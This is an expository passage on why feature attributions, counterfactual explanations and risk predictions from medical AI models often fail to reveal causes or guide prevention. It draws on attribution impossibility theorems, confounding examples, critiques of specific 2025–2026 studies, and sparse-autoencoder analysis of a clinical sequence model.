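LIME, another attribution method, makes many altered copies of a patient's record, runs the risk model on them, and fits a simple model to the predictions, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that when the simple model is linear, its coefficients serve as the attributions.

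LIME's result depends on how quickly the weight falls with distance. In the two-factor example, weighting all four combinations equally gives 10 points for smoking and 6 for high blood pressure, the same as SHAP, but the fitted line then predicts a risk of 18% for a patient whose modelled risk is 20%. If each change to a record cuts the record's weight to a tenth, smoking gets about 13.3 points and high blood pressure about 9.3, close to the effects of removing each factor. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's rule-of-thumb weights and derive the weights that make the regression return Shapley values.

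For images, the usual display is a *saliency map*, which colours each pixel by its influence on the output. The simplest kind measures how much the output would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. A map can show that a network is sensitive to an area, such as the one around the fovea in the retinal photographs, but not which feature it detects there.

A saliency map can also look convincing without depending much on the model. A basic check is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't show what the network learned, and may only be tracing edges in the picture. Sarpong and Commey list failures of such checks among the known problems of attribution methods.

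Krishna and colleagues compared six feature attribution methods on four tasks. For each prediction, they ranked the features by importance under each method and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. The median agreement was below 0.5. Two doctors using different software could therefore get noticeably different lists of important features for the same patient from the same model. The methods make different comparisons, so disagreement alone doesn't show that any of them is wrong.

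Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, tested whether attributions predict a model's behaviour. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular, such as credit applications and chemical measurements of wine, and three made up of small images. They then picked 20 cases for each dataset. For each feature they tested, they asked whether raising it increases the output more than lowering it does, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to it. To find the true answers, they made 20 copies of the case, moved the feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and ran the model on each copy.

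SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from a baseline to the case being explained. LIME and simple slopes did much better on some of the datasets with ordinary features, but on the images no method was clearly better than chance. The experiments show that these failures occur in networks trained in the normal way on real data, but they don't give an error rate for medical models, because none of the networks predicted disease risk.

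### One attribution, opposite models

The theorem in the same work explains why SHAP can fail so badly. It applies to any attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the attributions add up to the prediction for this case minus the average prediction over the baseline data.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and its own baseline values.

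Both sound desirable, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The trouble is easiest to see in a model with one feature, where completeness alone fixes the attribution. Suppose half the people in the baseline data have a systolic blood pressure of 120 and half have 160, and the patient's is 140. Two models give these risks:

| Blood pressure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 4% | 12% |
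| 140 (the patient) | 10% | 10% |
| 160 | 12% | 4% |

The average over the baseline data is 8% in both models, so the patient's blood pressure gets an attribution of +2 points in both. Lowering the blood pressure would reduce the predicted risk in model A and increase it in model B. Someone who saw only the +2 couldn't tell which model they had. One reason to examine a model is to find out whether it has learned something a doctor might dismiss as absurd, like model B's response to blood pressure or what the pneumonia models learned about asthma.

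An attribution of zero can be just as misleading. If the risks were 4%, 8% and 12%, the patient's 8% would equal the average and the attribution would be zero, although lowering their blood pressure to 120 would halve the modelled risk. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a Shapley value near zero doesn't imply that a feature has no effect. They give the example of a cancer research team that used such values to conclude that certain entry rules for clinical trials had no effect on the trial's result.

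Bilodeau and colleagues use the same idea to prove the general result that, for every possible attribution and every possible behaviour near the patient, some model has both. A complete attribution depends on the model's behaviour over the whole baseline, so the model's behaviour elsewhere can offset any behaviour near the patient. Linearity lets the proof deal with a model's features one at a time.

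The result concerns a user who tries to tell two kinds of model behaviour apart, such as a rising risk and a falling one, from the attribution alone. Sensitivity is the user's chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity the chance of recognising a rising one, each measured on the model of that kind that is hardest to recognise. By the theorem, specificity can't exceed 1 minus sensitivity, a limit that a coin toss already reaches with 50% for each. A user who recognises every falling model at least 90% of the time will therefore mistake some rising model for a falling one at least 90% of the time.

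The theorem requires that the feature vary continuously around the patient's value and that some of the baseline data lie outside the range that the question is about. The user must also be unable to rule out a wide class of models, including those that behave in the chosen way near the patient and follow a few straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size can behave this way. If the user knows that the model is a straight line, the theorem doesn't apply, because a positive attribution for a value above the average then means the risk rises with the feature.

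Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would extend to features with more than a few discrete values. This excludes yes-or-no diagnoses, which make up most of Delphi-2M's input, but attributions to them can still have the wrong sign. Suppose the modelled risk is 4% with neither of two factors, 12% with only the first, 14% with only the second and 10% with both. For a patient with both, the second factor gets an attribution of +4 percentage points, even though removing it raises the modelled risk from 10% to 12%.

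Bilodeau and colleagues chose curves at random from a family of very simple ones and proved that the sign of a complete and linear attribution gives the wrong direction for at least a quarter of them. This result, like the experiments, answers the objection that the theorem concerns the hardest models, which training might never produce.

The theorem shows how little completeness and linearity reveal about a model's behaviour near one patient. Sarpong and Commey describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, but that is a different claim, since SHAP satisfies both properties.

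Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reached a related conclusion by asking whether an explanation narrows down which models a user could be looking at. SHAP doesn't narrow them down if the user knows only that the model is a decision tree (a branching series of questions about the features), and neither does a slope if the user knows only that the model is smooth. They also derived conditions under which such explanations are informative, so knowing more about the model can make an attribution more useful.

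### Putting the question to the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running the model to find out. In the first example, a doctor who wants to know how the risk estimate depends on high blood pressure can change that input and see the estimate fall from 20% to 10%, without needing an attribution. Similarly, someone could test whether a pneumonia network uses the metal marker in the corner of an X-ray by covering the marker and running the network again.

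A feature with many possible values takes more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues consider a model whose output can't change faster than its input, and ask whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. The test tries random values and reports that the model is sensitive only if at least one of them moves the output that far, so it never gives a false alarm. By their formula, five runs give a better than 90% chance of detecting the sensitivity when one feature changes. The same chance takes about 20,000 runs when ten features can change together. That many runs is practical for a small model, but the number grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method can't search for every pattern among a thousand diagnoses.

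Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for very small changes, the slope at the patient's own value reliably shows whether the output is sensitive. SHAP can still do no better than guessing in this setting.

Direct questions can also describe impossible patients, so the person asking has to choose changes that make sense together. The answer applies only to the model, as with the blood pressure tablets in PREDICT.

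### Agreement with the medical literature

Researchers often defend an attribution by showing that it matches what doctors already know. In *Trustworthy Chronic Disease Risk Prediction For Self-Directed Preventive Care*, Le and Ton (2025) made this the main test of their models. They used a 2023 telephone survey of American adults and kept the 154,475 people with complete answers. They trained neural networks to predict 13 chronic diseases from 38 facts about each person, such as weight, smoking, exercise and employment. They then ran SHAP on 500 randomly chosen people, listed the three most influential features for each disease, and looked for medical publications that supported them.

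The evidence is much weaker than Le and Ton suggest. They conclude that the literature supports every feature on the list as a cause of its disease, and that their approach "can be broadly trusted for chronic disease prediction".

Employment was the top feature for eight of the 13 diseases, including heart attack, stroke and kidney disease, and among the top three for 11. Le and Ton say that employment stands in for age, which was not an input. This is plausible, because 61% of retired people in the survey had high blood pressure compared with 14% of students. They treat marital status the same way, since widowed people tend to be older. But the publications they cite are then about age rather than the features the models used. People could also answer the employment question by saying they were unable to work, which Le and Ton say is more likely to be a consequence of disease than a cause.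 Their analysis doesn't separate the influence of this answer from that of age.

They also left general health, physical health and days of poor health out of the ranking because these were probably consequences of disease. That is sensible if the goal is a list of causes, but the published list is then not simply what the models relied on most. Other likely consequences stayed in. Difficulty walking ranked third for stroke, which often impairs walking. Poor mental health ranked first for depressive disorder, where it is close to being the condition itself. Respondents reported their diseases and the other facts in the same interview, so the survey can't show which came first.

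A ranking by influence also doesn't show whether a factor raises or lowers the predicted risk. For skin cancer other than melanoma, Le and Ton support the influence of education with a finding that the disease is more common in more developed places. For most other cancers, they support it with a finding that poorer people have more colorectal cancer. The number of days people drank alcohol ranked third for diabetes, but the article doesn't say whether the model linked more drinking with more diabetes or with less. If a finding in either direction counts as support, a model can learn a relationship backwards and still appear to be supported.

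Some of the matches aren't supported as written. Le and Ton say that heart disease becomes more common with age, but they summarize the research they cite as finding the opposite, with two to three times as much heart disease at ages 35 to 64 as at 65 to 94. For the link between heavy drinking and kidney disease, they cite an article whose title is about perfluoroalkyl chemicals, a group of industrial pollutants.

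Even with perfect citations, the test would need a comparison with three features picked at random. Those might do nearly as well, because most of the 38 inputs have some published connection to most common diseases. Le and Ton didn't make this comparison. They do acknowledge that agreement with the literature doesn't guarantee a trustworthy model and could reinforce existing mistakes, such as doctors' tendency to overlook heart disease in women.

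A mismatch between a model's list of risk factors and medical knowledge can still be a useful warning. A doctor would question a list that showed asthma protecting people from death by pneumonia. But this check would also flag a true risk factor that nobody has studied. It would miss shortcuts that resemble medical knowledge, possibly including Delphi-2M's link between hospital diagnoses and septicaemia.

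*Explainable AI for Data-Driven Design of High-Dimensional Predictive Studies* (Yan, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) used SHAP to suggest testable changes to a readable model that predicted falls in 245,614 Scottish patients over 50. The researchers trained a more complex model, and its attributions suggested dropping 22 of the readable model's 58 features, allowing curved relationships for two, and adding 221 pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. In patients kept out of training, these changes raised the readable model's C statistic from 0.805 to 0.815, compared with 0.820 for the complex model.

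The gain is small, but it is evidence that the attributions' suggestions, taken together, reflect something real. Yan and colleagues also say that existing literature supports every recommendation, including all 221 pairs. But support for so many suggestions is due more to the size of the medical literature than to the model.

*Does Lifestyle Information Improve Hypertension Prediction?* (2026) adds the kind of comparison that Le and Ton's test lacked. It compares models trained on people's real lifestyle answers with models trained on the same answers shuffled among those people, which destroyed any link with blood pressure. The real answers received more attribution than the shuffled ones, so the models had found some information in them. But in an exploratory analysis of untreated adults, adding lifestyle features generally improved the AUC only slightly. These features also ranked among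 the ten most influential in only some models, so a patient could see exercise on one model's list but not on another's, even though both had learned from the same records.

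## Why does a risk prediction not show how to prevent disease?

A model can use exercise to predict high blood pressure because people who exercise differ in risk from people who don't. But a patient usually wants to know whether their own risk would fall if they started exercising, and training a model to predict high blood pressure does not estimate that change.

### Observing a feature and setting it

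Take 1,000 smokers and 1,000 non-smokers. Among the smokers, 800 carry a lighter and 10% develop a certain disease. Among the non-smokers, 200 carry a lighter and 1% develop the disease. Within each group, the lighter makes no difference. The table counts the people who become ill:

| | Smokers | Non-smokers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry a lighter | 80 of 800 | 2 of 200 | 82 of 1,000 (8.2%) |
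| Carry no lighter | 20 of 200 | 8 of 800 | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) |

A model using only whether each person carried a lighter would predict a disease risk of 8.2% for carriers and 2.8% for everyone else. These predictions would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.63. But taking away every lighter would not prevent any cases, and 110 of the 2,000 people, or 5.5%, would still develop the disease.

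Statisticians write P(Y | X = x) for the risk of disease Y among people observed to have the value x of a feature X. They write P(Y | do(X = x)) for the risk if everyone's X were set to x. The *causal effect* of the feature is the difference in this second risk between two values of x. Among people observed without a lighter, the risk is 2.8%. The risk would be 5.5% if nobody were allowed a lighter and also 5.5% if everyone had to carry one, so the causal effect of lighters is zero.

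Smoking is a *confounder* here, a common cause of the feature and the disease that makes them associated even though neither affects the other. If C stands for all the confounders, the two risks are:

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | X = x, C = c) × P(C = c | X = x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, C = c) × P(C = c)

Both formulas average the risk over the values of C, but with different weights. Of the people who carry a lighter, 80% smoke, so their observed risk is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%. Half of all people smoke, and handing out lighters wouldn't change that, so the risk if everyone were given a lighter would be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 1% = 5.5%.

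This correction requires data on who smokes. Without that data, adding more patients doesn't help, because a million patients would only give more precise estimates of the same 8.2% and 2.8%.

### One table, opposite advice

The same table, with the same numbers, could describe salt and blood pressure. The rows would be people who eat a lot of salt and people who eat little, and the columns would be high and normal blood pressure. A model trained on these records would match the lighter model exactly. But if salt raises blood pressure, high blood pressure causes the disease, and nothing else connects diet with the disease, persuading people who eat a lot of salt to eat little would cut their risk from 8.2% to 2.8%.

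High blood pressure is a *mediator* in this example, a step on the path from a cause to its outcome. A model that has both salt intake and blood pressure needs only blood pressure, since salt adds no information once blood pressure is known. Someone reading the model's weights would wrongly conclude that diet doesn't matter. Correcting for blood pressure removes a real effect of salt, even though the same correction for smoking rightly removes a false effect of lighters. The table doesn't show which situation applies, so people have to rely on outside knowledge, such as the fact that carrying a lighter doesn't make someone a smoker.

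Some mediators also can't be measured until after the decision they would inform. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, predicted whether fertility treatment would lead to a live birth. The most influential features were the woman's age and a score for the transferred embryos. Age probably acts partly through the embryos, so its attribution may leave out some of its effect. The model's AUC was 0.762, but a version restricted to facts available before treatment reached only 0.693. The extra accuracy depends on information that a couple doesn't yet have when deciding whether to begin.

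Many good predictors are effects of the disease. Das and Tan (2026), in *From Signals to Causes*, a conceptual article without experiments, set this out in three equations:

- D = f(R, U₁)
- X = g(D, A, U₂)
- Y = h(D, U₃)

D is the hidden state of the disease, and R stands for its causes, such as smoking. X is what a doctor can measure, such as a CT scan, and A covers the scanner and its settings. Y is the patient's outcome, and each U stands for everything else, including chance. X may predict Y very well because both depend on D, but X doesn't appear in the equation for Y. Erasing a tumour from the scan would lower a model's estimate but leave the patient just as ill. Das and Tan call the scanner a confounder, using the word more loosely than usual, since the scanner in their equations affects the image and not the disease.

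Training for accuracy can favour a disease's effects over its causes. In *Adaptive-CaRe*, Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026) created artificial patients whose disease depended on two causes and on chance. They also gave each patient a symptom, a number that averaged 2 in people with the disease and −2 in people without it, with a standard deviation of 1. The symptom alone separates the groups with an AUC above 0.99. Another feature had the same distribution in the training data but became random noise in the test data, as a shortcut learned at one hospital might at another. The training data therefore provided no basis for choosing the symptom, which stayed predictive, over this feature.

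If the digestive diagnoses in Delphi-2M's pancreatic cancer example were early symptoms of the cancer, treating them would not have prevented it. Doctors often diagnose a symptom before the disease causing it, so an earlier date in the record doesn't make a diagnosis a cause. Shmatko and colleagues' warning against causal interpretations therefore applies even though Delphi-2M appears to capture the order of events.

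Treatment can also hide a risk. Suppose 1,000 people have a condition that gives them a 20% chance of a stroke, and doctors treat 900 of them with a drug that halves the chance. The treated group has 90 strokes and the untreated group has 20, so a model without data on who took the drug predicts a risk of 11%. This is accurate under current practice, but if a clinic then treats only people with a predicted risk above 15%, the 900 will lose the drug and their risk will return to 20%. The pneumonia models made a similar error about asthma. Adding treatment as an input doesn't fix the problem, because doctors choose whom to treat, and that choice made blood pressure tablets look harmful in PREDICT.

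### Changing the input and changing the patient

A *counterfactual explanation* describes what would have to be different about a patient for the predicted risk to change, such as "your risk would be below 5% if your weight were 8 kg lower". Software finds one by searching for the record closest to the patient's that has a predicted risk below a chosen limit. The search can exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

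The lighter model would produce the sentence "your risk would be 2.8% instead of 8.2% if you carried no lighter". This correctly describes the model's arithmetic and nothing more, although it sounds like advice. In causal research, a counterfactual is what would have happened to the same person under a different condition. Das and Tan calculate it by putting a different value of R into the equation for D and keeping each U as it was for that person. This requires equations that describe how the disease arises, which a prediction model doesn't contain.

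Even when a feature is a real cause, editing it in the record can describe a different change from the one the patient would make. Losing weight also affects blood pressure and blood sugar, but software that edits only the weight leaves those at their old values. Past exposure also matters, but Delphi-2M's three smoking indicators are for smokers, occasional smokers and people who never smoked, with no separate one for people who have quit. Shmatko and colleagues simulated people's health from the age of 60 and found that the model reproduced the differences in disease between heavier and lighter smokers at 70 to 75. This is a good test of prediction, but it compares different people. Switching a smoker's indicator to "never" simulates someone who resembles the people in UK Biobank who never smoked, including any other ways their lives differed from smokers' lives.

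In *Non-invasive opportunistic screening for diabetes mellitus*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried such changes on a whole group. They trained a combination of models on a public dataset of 1,879 people, 752 of whom had diabetes. One version used only 21 facts that people could report themselves, including symptoms such as thirst and frequent urination. Of the 376 people kept out of training, it flagged 340 as high-risk.

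They then edited the records of those 340 people. They set diet quality, sleep quality and physical activity to the best values in the file, and smoking and alcohol to the lowest. They also reduced body mass index by 10% for anyone above 24.

| Change to the records | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.504 |
| Sleep | 0.485 |
| Diet, sleep and alcohol | 0.459 |
| All six features | 0.452 |

Zhang and colleagues picked diet, sleep and alcohol because these had the highest SHAP values among the six factors. Changing them moved 221 of the 340 people below the high-risk threshold. Changing smoking or body mass index on its own had almost no effect. A patient who took the results as advice would work on sleeping better and might ignore excess weight.

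The model's results don't show how to prevent diabetes. Its AUC was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.49 to 0.61, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing. The model flagged 340 of the 376 people, including 139 of the 150 with diabetes, but choosing 340 people at random would catch about 136 of those with diabetes. The file recorded diabetes and habits at the same time, so the score estimates whether someone already has diabetes. Sleeping better from tomorrow can't change whether a person has diabetes today, and the diabetes could be disturbing their sleep. Zhang and colleagues describe the file as coming from a single centre but don't name the centre, and the data are on Kaggle, where anyone can post datasets.

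Zhang and colleagues also report that the average score fell significantly (p < 0.001). The test compares the model's output before and after the researchers changed its inputs, so it shows that the model responded consistently. Removing lighters from the records would also produce a significant fall. The researchers say several times that their simulation doesn't estimate causal effects. Yet they write of its "simulated benefit" and suggest that concentrating on three habits may be practical, which is hard to justify without treating the results as causal.

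Better data would remove some of these problems but not the main one, which is that a factor that predicts disease may not cause it. Barki, Chouchen and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, that a habit with a high SHAP value may stand in for a confounder that nobody can modify. Changing the habit would then leave the person's cancer risk unchanged, however accurate the model.

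### When acting on a prediction makes it come true

A model can also cause harm even when its predictions are accurate and nobody misreads its features. Suppose a hospital gives intensive treatment to 200 patients with severe infections, 100 of whom are frail. Sixty of the frail patients and ten of the others die. A model trained on their records correctly predicts a 60% risk of death for frail patients and 10% for the rest. The hospital decides that intensive treatment is futile for patients whose predicted risk is above 50%. It gives the next 100 frail patients comfort care instead, and 90 of them die, compared with 60 of the 100 who were treated.

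| | Deaths among frail patients | Deaths among other patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone treated | 60 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.77 |
| Frail patients untreated | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.90 |

Thirty more people have died, yet the model now ranks patients better than before. The hospital may notice that the model predicted 60 deaths among frail patients and 90 occurred. But if it retrains the model on the new records, the model will predict a 90% risk for these patients. That prediction will be perfectly calibrated and will seem to confirm that treatment was pointless. This is a *self-fulfilling prediction*. The hospital needed to compare the risk with treatment (60%) to the risk without it (90%), and the original model could estimate only the first.

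Acting on a prediction can also make it look wrong. If a warning leads doctors to treat patients and prevents many of the predicted strokes, the model will appear to overestimate risk. Retraining it on those outcomes would then lower its estimates, as with the patients whose 20% risk appeared as 11%. A hospital that acts on a model therefore has to compare how patients fare with and without it, ideally by assigning its use at random, because accuracy alone can't show whether the model helped.

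### Evidence for preventive advice

In a *randomised trial*, researchers assign an intervention by chance. If a coin toss had determined who carried a lighter, about half of each group would have smoked, and the risk in both would have been close to 5.5%. Randomisation also balances confounders that nobody has thought of. The main assumption is that the groups stay comparable afterwards, which can fail if people drop out of one group because they are doing badly. Applying the result to other patients also assumes that they would respond in the same way.

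Trials of this kind have tested ways to protect older people's thinking and memory. Alzheimer Europe's *LatAM-FINGERS trial reports cognitive benefits from a lifestyle intervention* (2026) describes a trial of 1,065 adults aged 60 to 77 in 11 countries, all at increased risk of dementia. The intervention changed several parts of their lifestyle at once. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *WW-FINGERS FEATURED STUDY RESULTS*, the American trial U.S. POINTER also found that a structured lifestyle programme improved cognition. These results support offering such programmes to similar people, but they don't show which component helped, and better scores on cognitive tests don't show that the programmes prevent dementia.

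Where a trial would be unethical or take decades, researchers can *emulate a trial* from existing records. They write down the trial they would have liked to run, including who could enter, which treatments it would compare and when follow-up would start. They then find people in the records who fit each treatment group and adjust for the reasons doctors treated some and not others. They start everyone's follow-up at the treatment decision, because treated people must have survived long enough to be treated, and counting that earlier period as time on treatment would make the treatment look protective. This approach assumes that the records contain every important confounder. To study blood pressure tablets, for instance, researchers would need each patient's blood pressure from before the tablets.

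*Genetic instruments* use differences that people inherit largely by chance. Suppose carriers of a gene variant have a systolic blood pressure 2 points higher than other people, and a risk of heart disease 0.4 percentage points higher. Dividing 0.4 by 2 gives an effect of 0.2 percentage points of risk for each point of blood pressure. Habits that people take up later don't determine which variant they inherit, so they shouldn't confound the comparison. The calculation assumes that the variant affects heart disease only through blood pressure. If it also raised cholesterol, the estimate for blood pressure would wrongly include the harm from cholesterol. The estimate also reflects the effect of slightly higher pressure over a lifetime, which may differ from the effect of starting a drug at 60.

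An *explicit causal graph* is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Researchers can use it to decide which features to correct for. They would correct for smoking when estimating the effect of lighters, because the arrow runs from smoking to lighters, but not for blood pressure when estimating the effect of salt, because the arrow runs from salt to blood pressure. Every missing arrow is an assumption that one thing has no direct effect on another, and these assumptions usually come from medical knowledge.

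Computer programs can also search for a graph in the data by testing which features become independent once others are held constant. They generally assume that such independence means there is no causal link, rather than two effects that cancel out. The tests still may not show which way an arrow points. For example, the lighter and salt tables would produce identical results. Some programs also assume that the records contain every common cause. Bhasker and colleagues use one that doesn't, and they penalise a prediction model for relying on features outside the set this program selects. But they deliberately keep features in the set that share a hidden cause with the disease, because these improve predictions. If nobody had recorded smoking, the set could include a lighter. Their method is meant to produce predictions that hold up in other hospitals, not to identify what to change.

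A model can also *predict risk under treatment*, giving one estimate for the patient with the treatment and another without it. One way is to estimate the untreated risk from records and multiply it by the effect found in trials. Lin and colleagues used a trial ratio of 0.73 for blood pressure drugs, which would reduce an untreated risk of 20% to 14.6%. This assumes the ratio is the same for this patient as for the average trial participant. A model can instead learn different effects for different people, but if it learns them from ordinary records, it again needs data on every important confounder.

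These two estimates are harder to check than an ordinary prediction because each patient either takes the drug or doesn't, so nobody sees both outcomes for the same person. Researchers can still check the estimates for groups of people in a randomised trial. They can compare treated and untreated patients among those with a large predicted benefit, then do the same among those with a small one.

### FINGERS-7B's claim to predict interventions

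In April 2026, the Picower Institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced FINGERS-7B, an openly available model for preventing Alzheimer's disease. According to the announcement, the model uses a person's data to predict their risk, the likely course of their cognitive decline and "the effect of candidate interventions, from dietary change to therapeutics". By contrast, Delphi-2M's developers caution against using their model to predict the effects of interventions.

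*FINGERS-7B*, by Gollwitzer, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues, describes a model of the same name with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained it first on a very large collection of biological data related to the gut and brain, then on clinical data from World-Wide FINGERS, the network of prevention trials that includes LatAm-FINGERS and U.S. POINTER. They report an AUC of 0.92 for detecting Alzheimer's disease before symptoms appear, compared with 0.68 to 0.76 for established methods of analysing gut bacteria. These figures measure prediction, and even a perfect AUC would not show what effect changing someone's diet would have.

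The evidence closest to the claim is about who responds to a lifestyle programme. Gollwitzer and colleagues say that people the model classed as high-benefit had 2.3 times as much cognitive improvement under the programme. Their abstract gives no corresponding figure for a control group, so the ratio could be misleading. Suppose high-benefit people improved by 2.3 points with the programme and low-benefit people by 1 point. If similar people in the control group improved by 1.5 and 0.2 points, perhaps because they had practised the tests, the programme added 0.8 points for both groups. The model would then have predicted who improves, but not who benefits more from the programme. Trials in the network have the control groups needed to check this.

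The announcement describes the result differently, as "130% better responder stratification than prior art". A 130% increase is the same as 2.3 times, so both figures may refer to one finding. But a comparison between two groups of patients is a different result from one between two methods.

Gollwitzer and colleagues also attribute 23% to 41% of certain effects to pathways between the gut and the brain, and describe the model as "causally-motivated". Their network's trials randomly assign lifestyle programmes but not gut bacteria. People whose bacteria changed most may also have followed the programme most closely, and their exercise could have helped their memory without acting through the bacteria. Even in a randomised trial, therefore, estimating how much of an effect passes through a mediator such as gut bacteria requires assuming that no confounder links the mediator with the outcome.

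The project's partners have made more modest claims. In *Global Collaboration to Advance AI-Driven Discovery for Alzheimer's Prevention Announced*, from February 2026, the Davos Alzheimer's Collaborative presents the trial network as an opportunity to "further validate" the predictive models. It also describes FINGERS-7B as supporting the discovery of biomarkers. That is a reasonable use of associations, because later experiments can test them. The Picower Institute's announcement doesn't describe any test of the model's predictions about interventions. For now, the trial evidence for recommending a lifestyle programme is stronger than the evidence for using FINGERS-7B to tailor one to a particular person.

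### Decisions that need only a prediction

Some medical decisions don't depend on why a person is at risk. Suppose the disease in the lighter example is treatable if a scan finds it early, and a clinic can afford 1,000 scans. Scanning 1,000 people at random would find about 55 of the 110 cases. Scanning the people who carry lighters would find 82, whether or not lighters cause the disease.

Early symptoms can be good reasons to order a test, even though they are poor targets for prevention. If a cluster of digestive diagnoses often precedes pancreatic cancer, it may be worth looking for the cancer whether or not those conditions cause it. Shmatko and colleagues suggest using models like Delphi-2M to find people who are younger than the usual starting age for a screening programme but whose risk is high enough to justify it. They also propose adding up individual predictions to estimate how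 much care a region will need over the next 10 to 20 years. Restricting such models to known causes may exclude informative biomarkers, as Bhasker and colleagues note, and so could make the predictions worse.

Screening still depends on the causal claim that finding the disease early improves the outcome. Trials of the screening programme can establish this without explaining the risk model. The people at highest risk don't always gain the most from a test. For example, someone with a high risk of a slow-growing cancer may be too ill with another disease to benefit from finding it.

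With preventive drugs, too, a trial shows that the drug works, and a risk model helps doctors decide who should be offered it first. If a drug multiplies everyone's risk by 0.73, treating 1,000 people with an untreated risk of 20% prevents about 54 events, while treating 1,000 people with an untreated risk of 2% prevents about five.

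## What can be learned from inside a trained model?

A model may contain previously unknown information about a disease even if it can't be used to recommend prevention. Feature attribution relates a model's inputs to its prediction without showing the calculations in between. Other methods examine the network's *internal activity*, the numbers each layer calculates from a record and passes to the next.

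### Probes

A *probe* is a small model, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to predict one known fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose they want to know whether a disease model contains information about which of two hospitals a record came from. They run 2,000 records through the model and save one layer's activity for each record as a list of numbers. They train the probe on 1,000 of these lists, each labelled with the correct hospital, and test it on the rest. If the probe usually predicts the right hospital, the layer contains that information.

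Detecting the hospital with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it to predict disease, because later layers may ignore it. Even a network with random weights passes on some of the information in its inputs, so researchers should also try the probe on an untrained copy for comparison. Like testing a network one feature at a time, probing finds only what researchers think to look for.

### Sparse autoencoders

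A *sparse autoencoder* produces a list of candidate concepts without anyone naming them first. It is a small second network that learns only from the recorded activity of the first. If x is the activity for one record, the autoencoder rewrites it as a sum of learned directions:

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Each direction d is a list of numbers the same length as x, and z is the amount of that direction in this record. The constant b is the same for every record, and x̂ is the reconstruction. To get the amounts, the autoencoder multiplies x by a set of weights, adds a constant and sets negative results to zero. Researchers also call the directions features, but in this field "feature" can mean an input, so *internal features* is clearer.

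M is usually larger than the number of units, to allow for superposition. In the earlier example, two units stored concept A as (1, 0), B as (−0.5, 0.87) and C as (−0.5, −0.87). A record with A and B produces the activity (0.5, 0.87). An autoencoder that has learned the three directions can write this as one A plus one B. But two As, two Bs and one C give exactly the same numbers, so accurate reconstruction alone can't settle which concepts are present. Training therefore minimises the reconstruction error plus a charge for the amounts used:

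‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_M)

The penalty is 2λ for one A and one B, and 5λ for the other combination. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the amounts smaller.

The penalty also makes the estimated amounts too small. If the true amount of a concept is 1 and no other concept is present, the total is smallest at z = 1 − λ/2, so a λ of 0.2 gives an estimate of 0.9. Many researchers instead use a *top-k* rule, which keeps the k largest amounts, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.

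The next step is to find the records that most strongly activate an internal feature and look for what they share. A dictionary can have thousands of entries, so a language model is often used to name the features. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe the usual procedure for text, in which the language model compares passages that activate the feature strongly with passages that don't and proposes a concept for it.

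An internal feature's name is a guess until researchers test it by changing the model's activity. To remove feature i, they subtract zᵢdᵢ from x, which leaves the rest of the activity unchanged, including the part that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. They then run the remaining layers. If the name is right and the model uses the concept, the prediction should change in the way the name implies, and by more than it does when they remove randomly chosen internal features.

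### Inside a health-record model

In May 2026, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath applied these steps to FlatASCEND, a transformer with 14.5 million parameters, in *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*. Like Delphi-2M, FlatASCEND predicts the next event in a medical record and the time until it, but its records also contain test results and drugs. The researchers trained autoencoders at ten points in the network. Each autoencoder rewrote 384 numbers using 3,072 features, of which only 16 could be active at once.

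At the start of the network, 45.7% of the internal features responded to a single kind of event, such as one test result. By layer 6, only 0.5% did, and the average feature responded to about 30 kinds. The feature most strongly associated with death combined a high level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases, with a high white blood cell count. Another combined three types of drug that intensive-care doctors use to sedate patients on ventilators. Sainsbury and colleagues picked their examples from the tidier features, so most features are probably harder to name.

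They also checked how much information the rewriting lost. At layer 6, the reconstruction captured 85% of the variation in activity for outpatients and about 90% for one set of intensive-care patients. To see whether the missing part mattered, they trained logistic regressions to predict death from the internal features, from the original activity, and from a simple count of the events in each record. They used only the first 48 hours of intensive care, or the first year of outpatient records, because entries near the end of a record, such as an order for comfort care, can reveal the outcome.

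| Records | Internal features | Original activity | Event counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, 208 hospitals | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.827 |
| Intensive care, one hospital | 0.836 | 0.914 | 0.864 |
| Outpatients, one hospital | 0.697 | 0.800 | 0.785 |

These values are AUCs, and the outpatient row is based on only 41 deaths. In two of the three datasets, the internal features did worse than counting events, which requires no neural network. On complete intensive-care records, the features had scored above 0.99, higher than the original activity, but those records included the entries that reveal the outcome.

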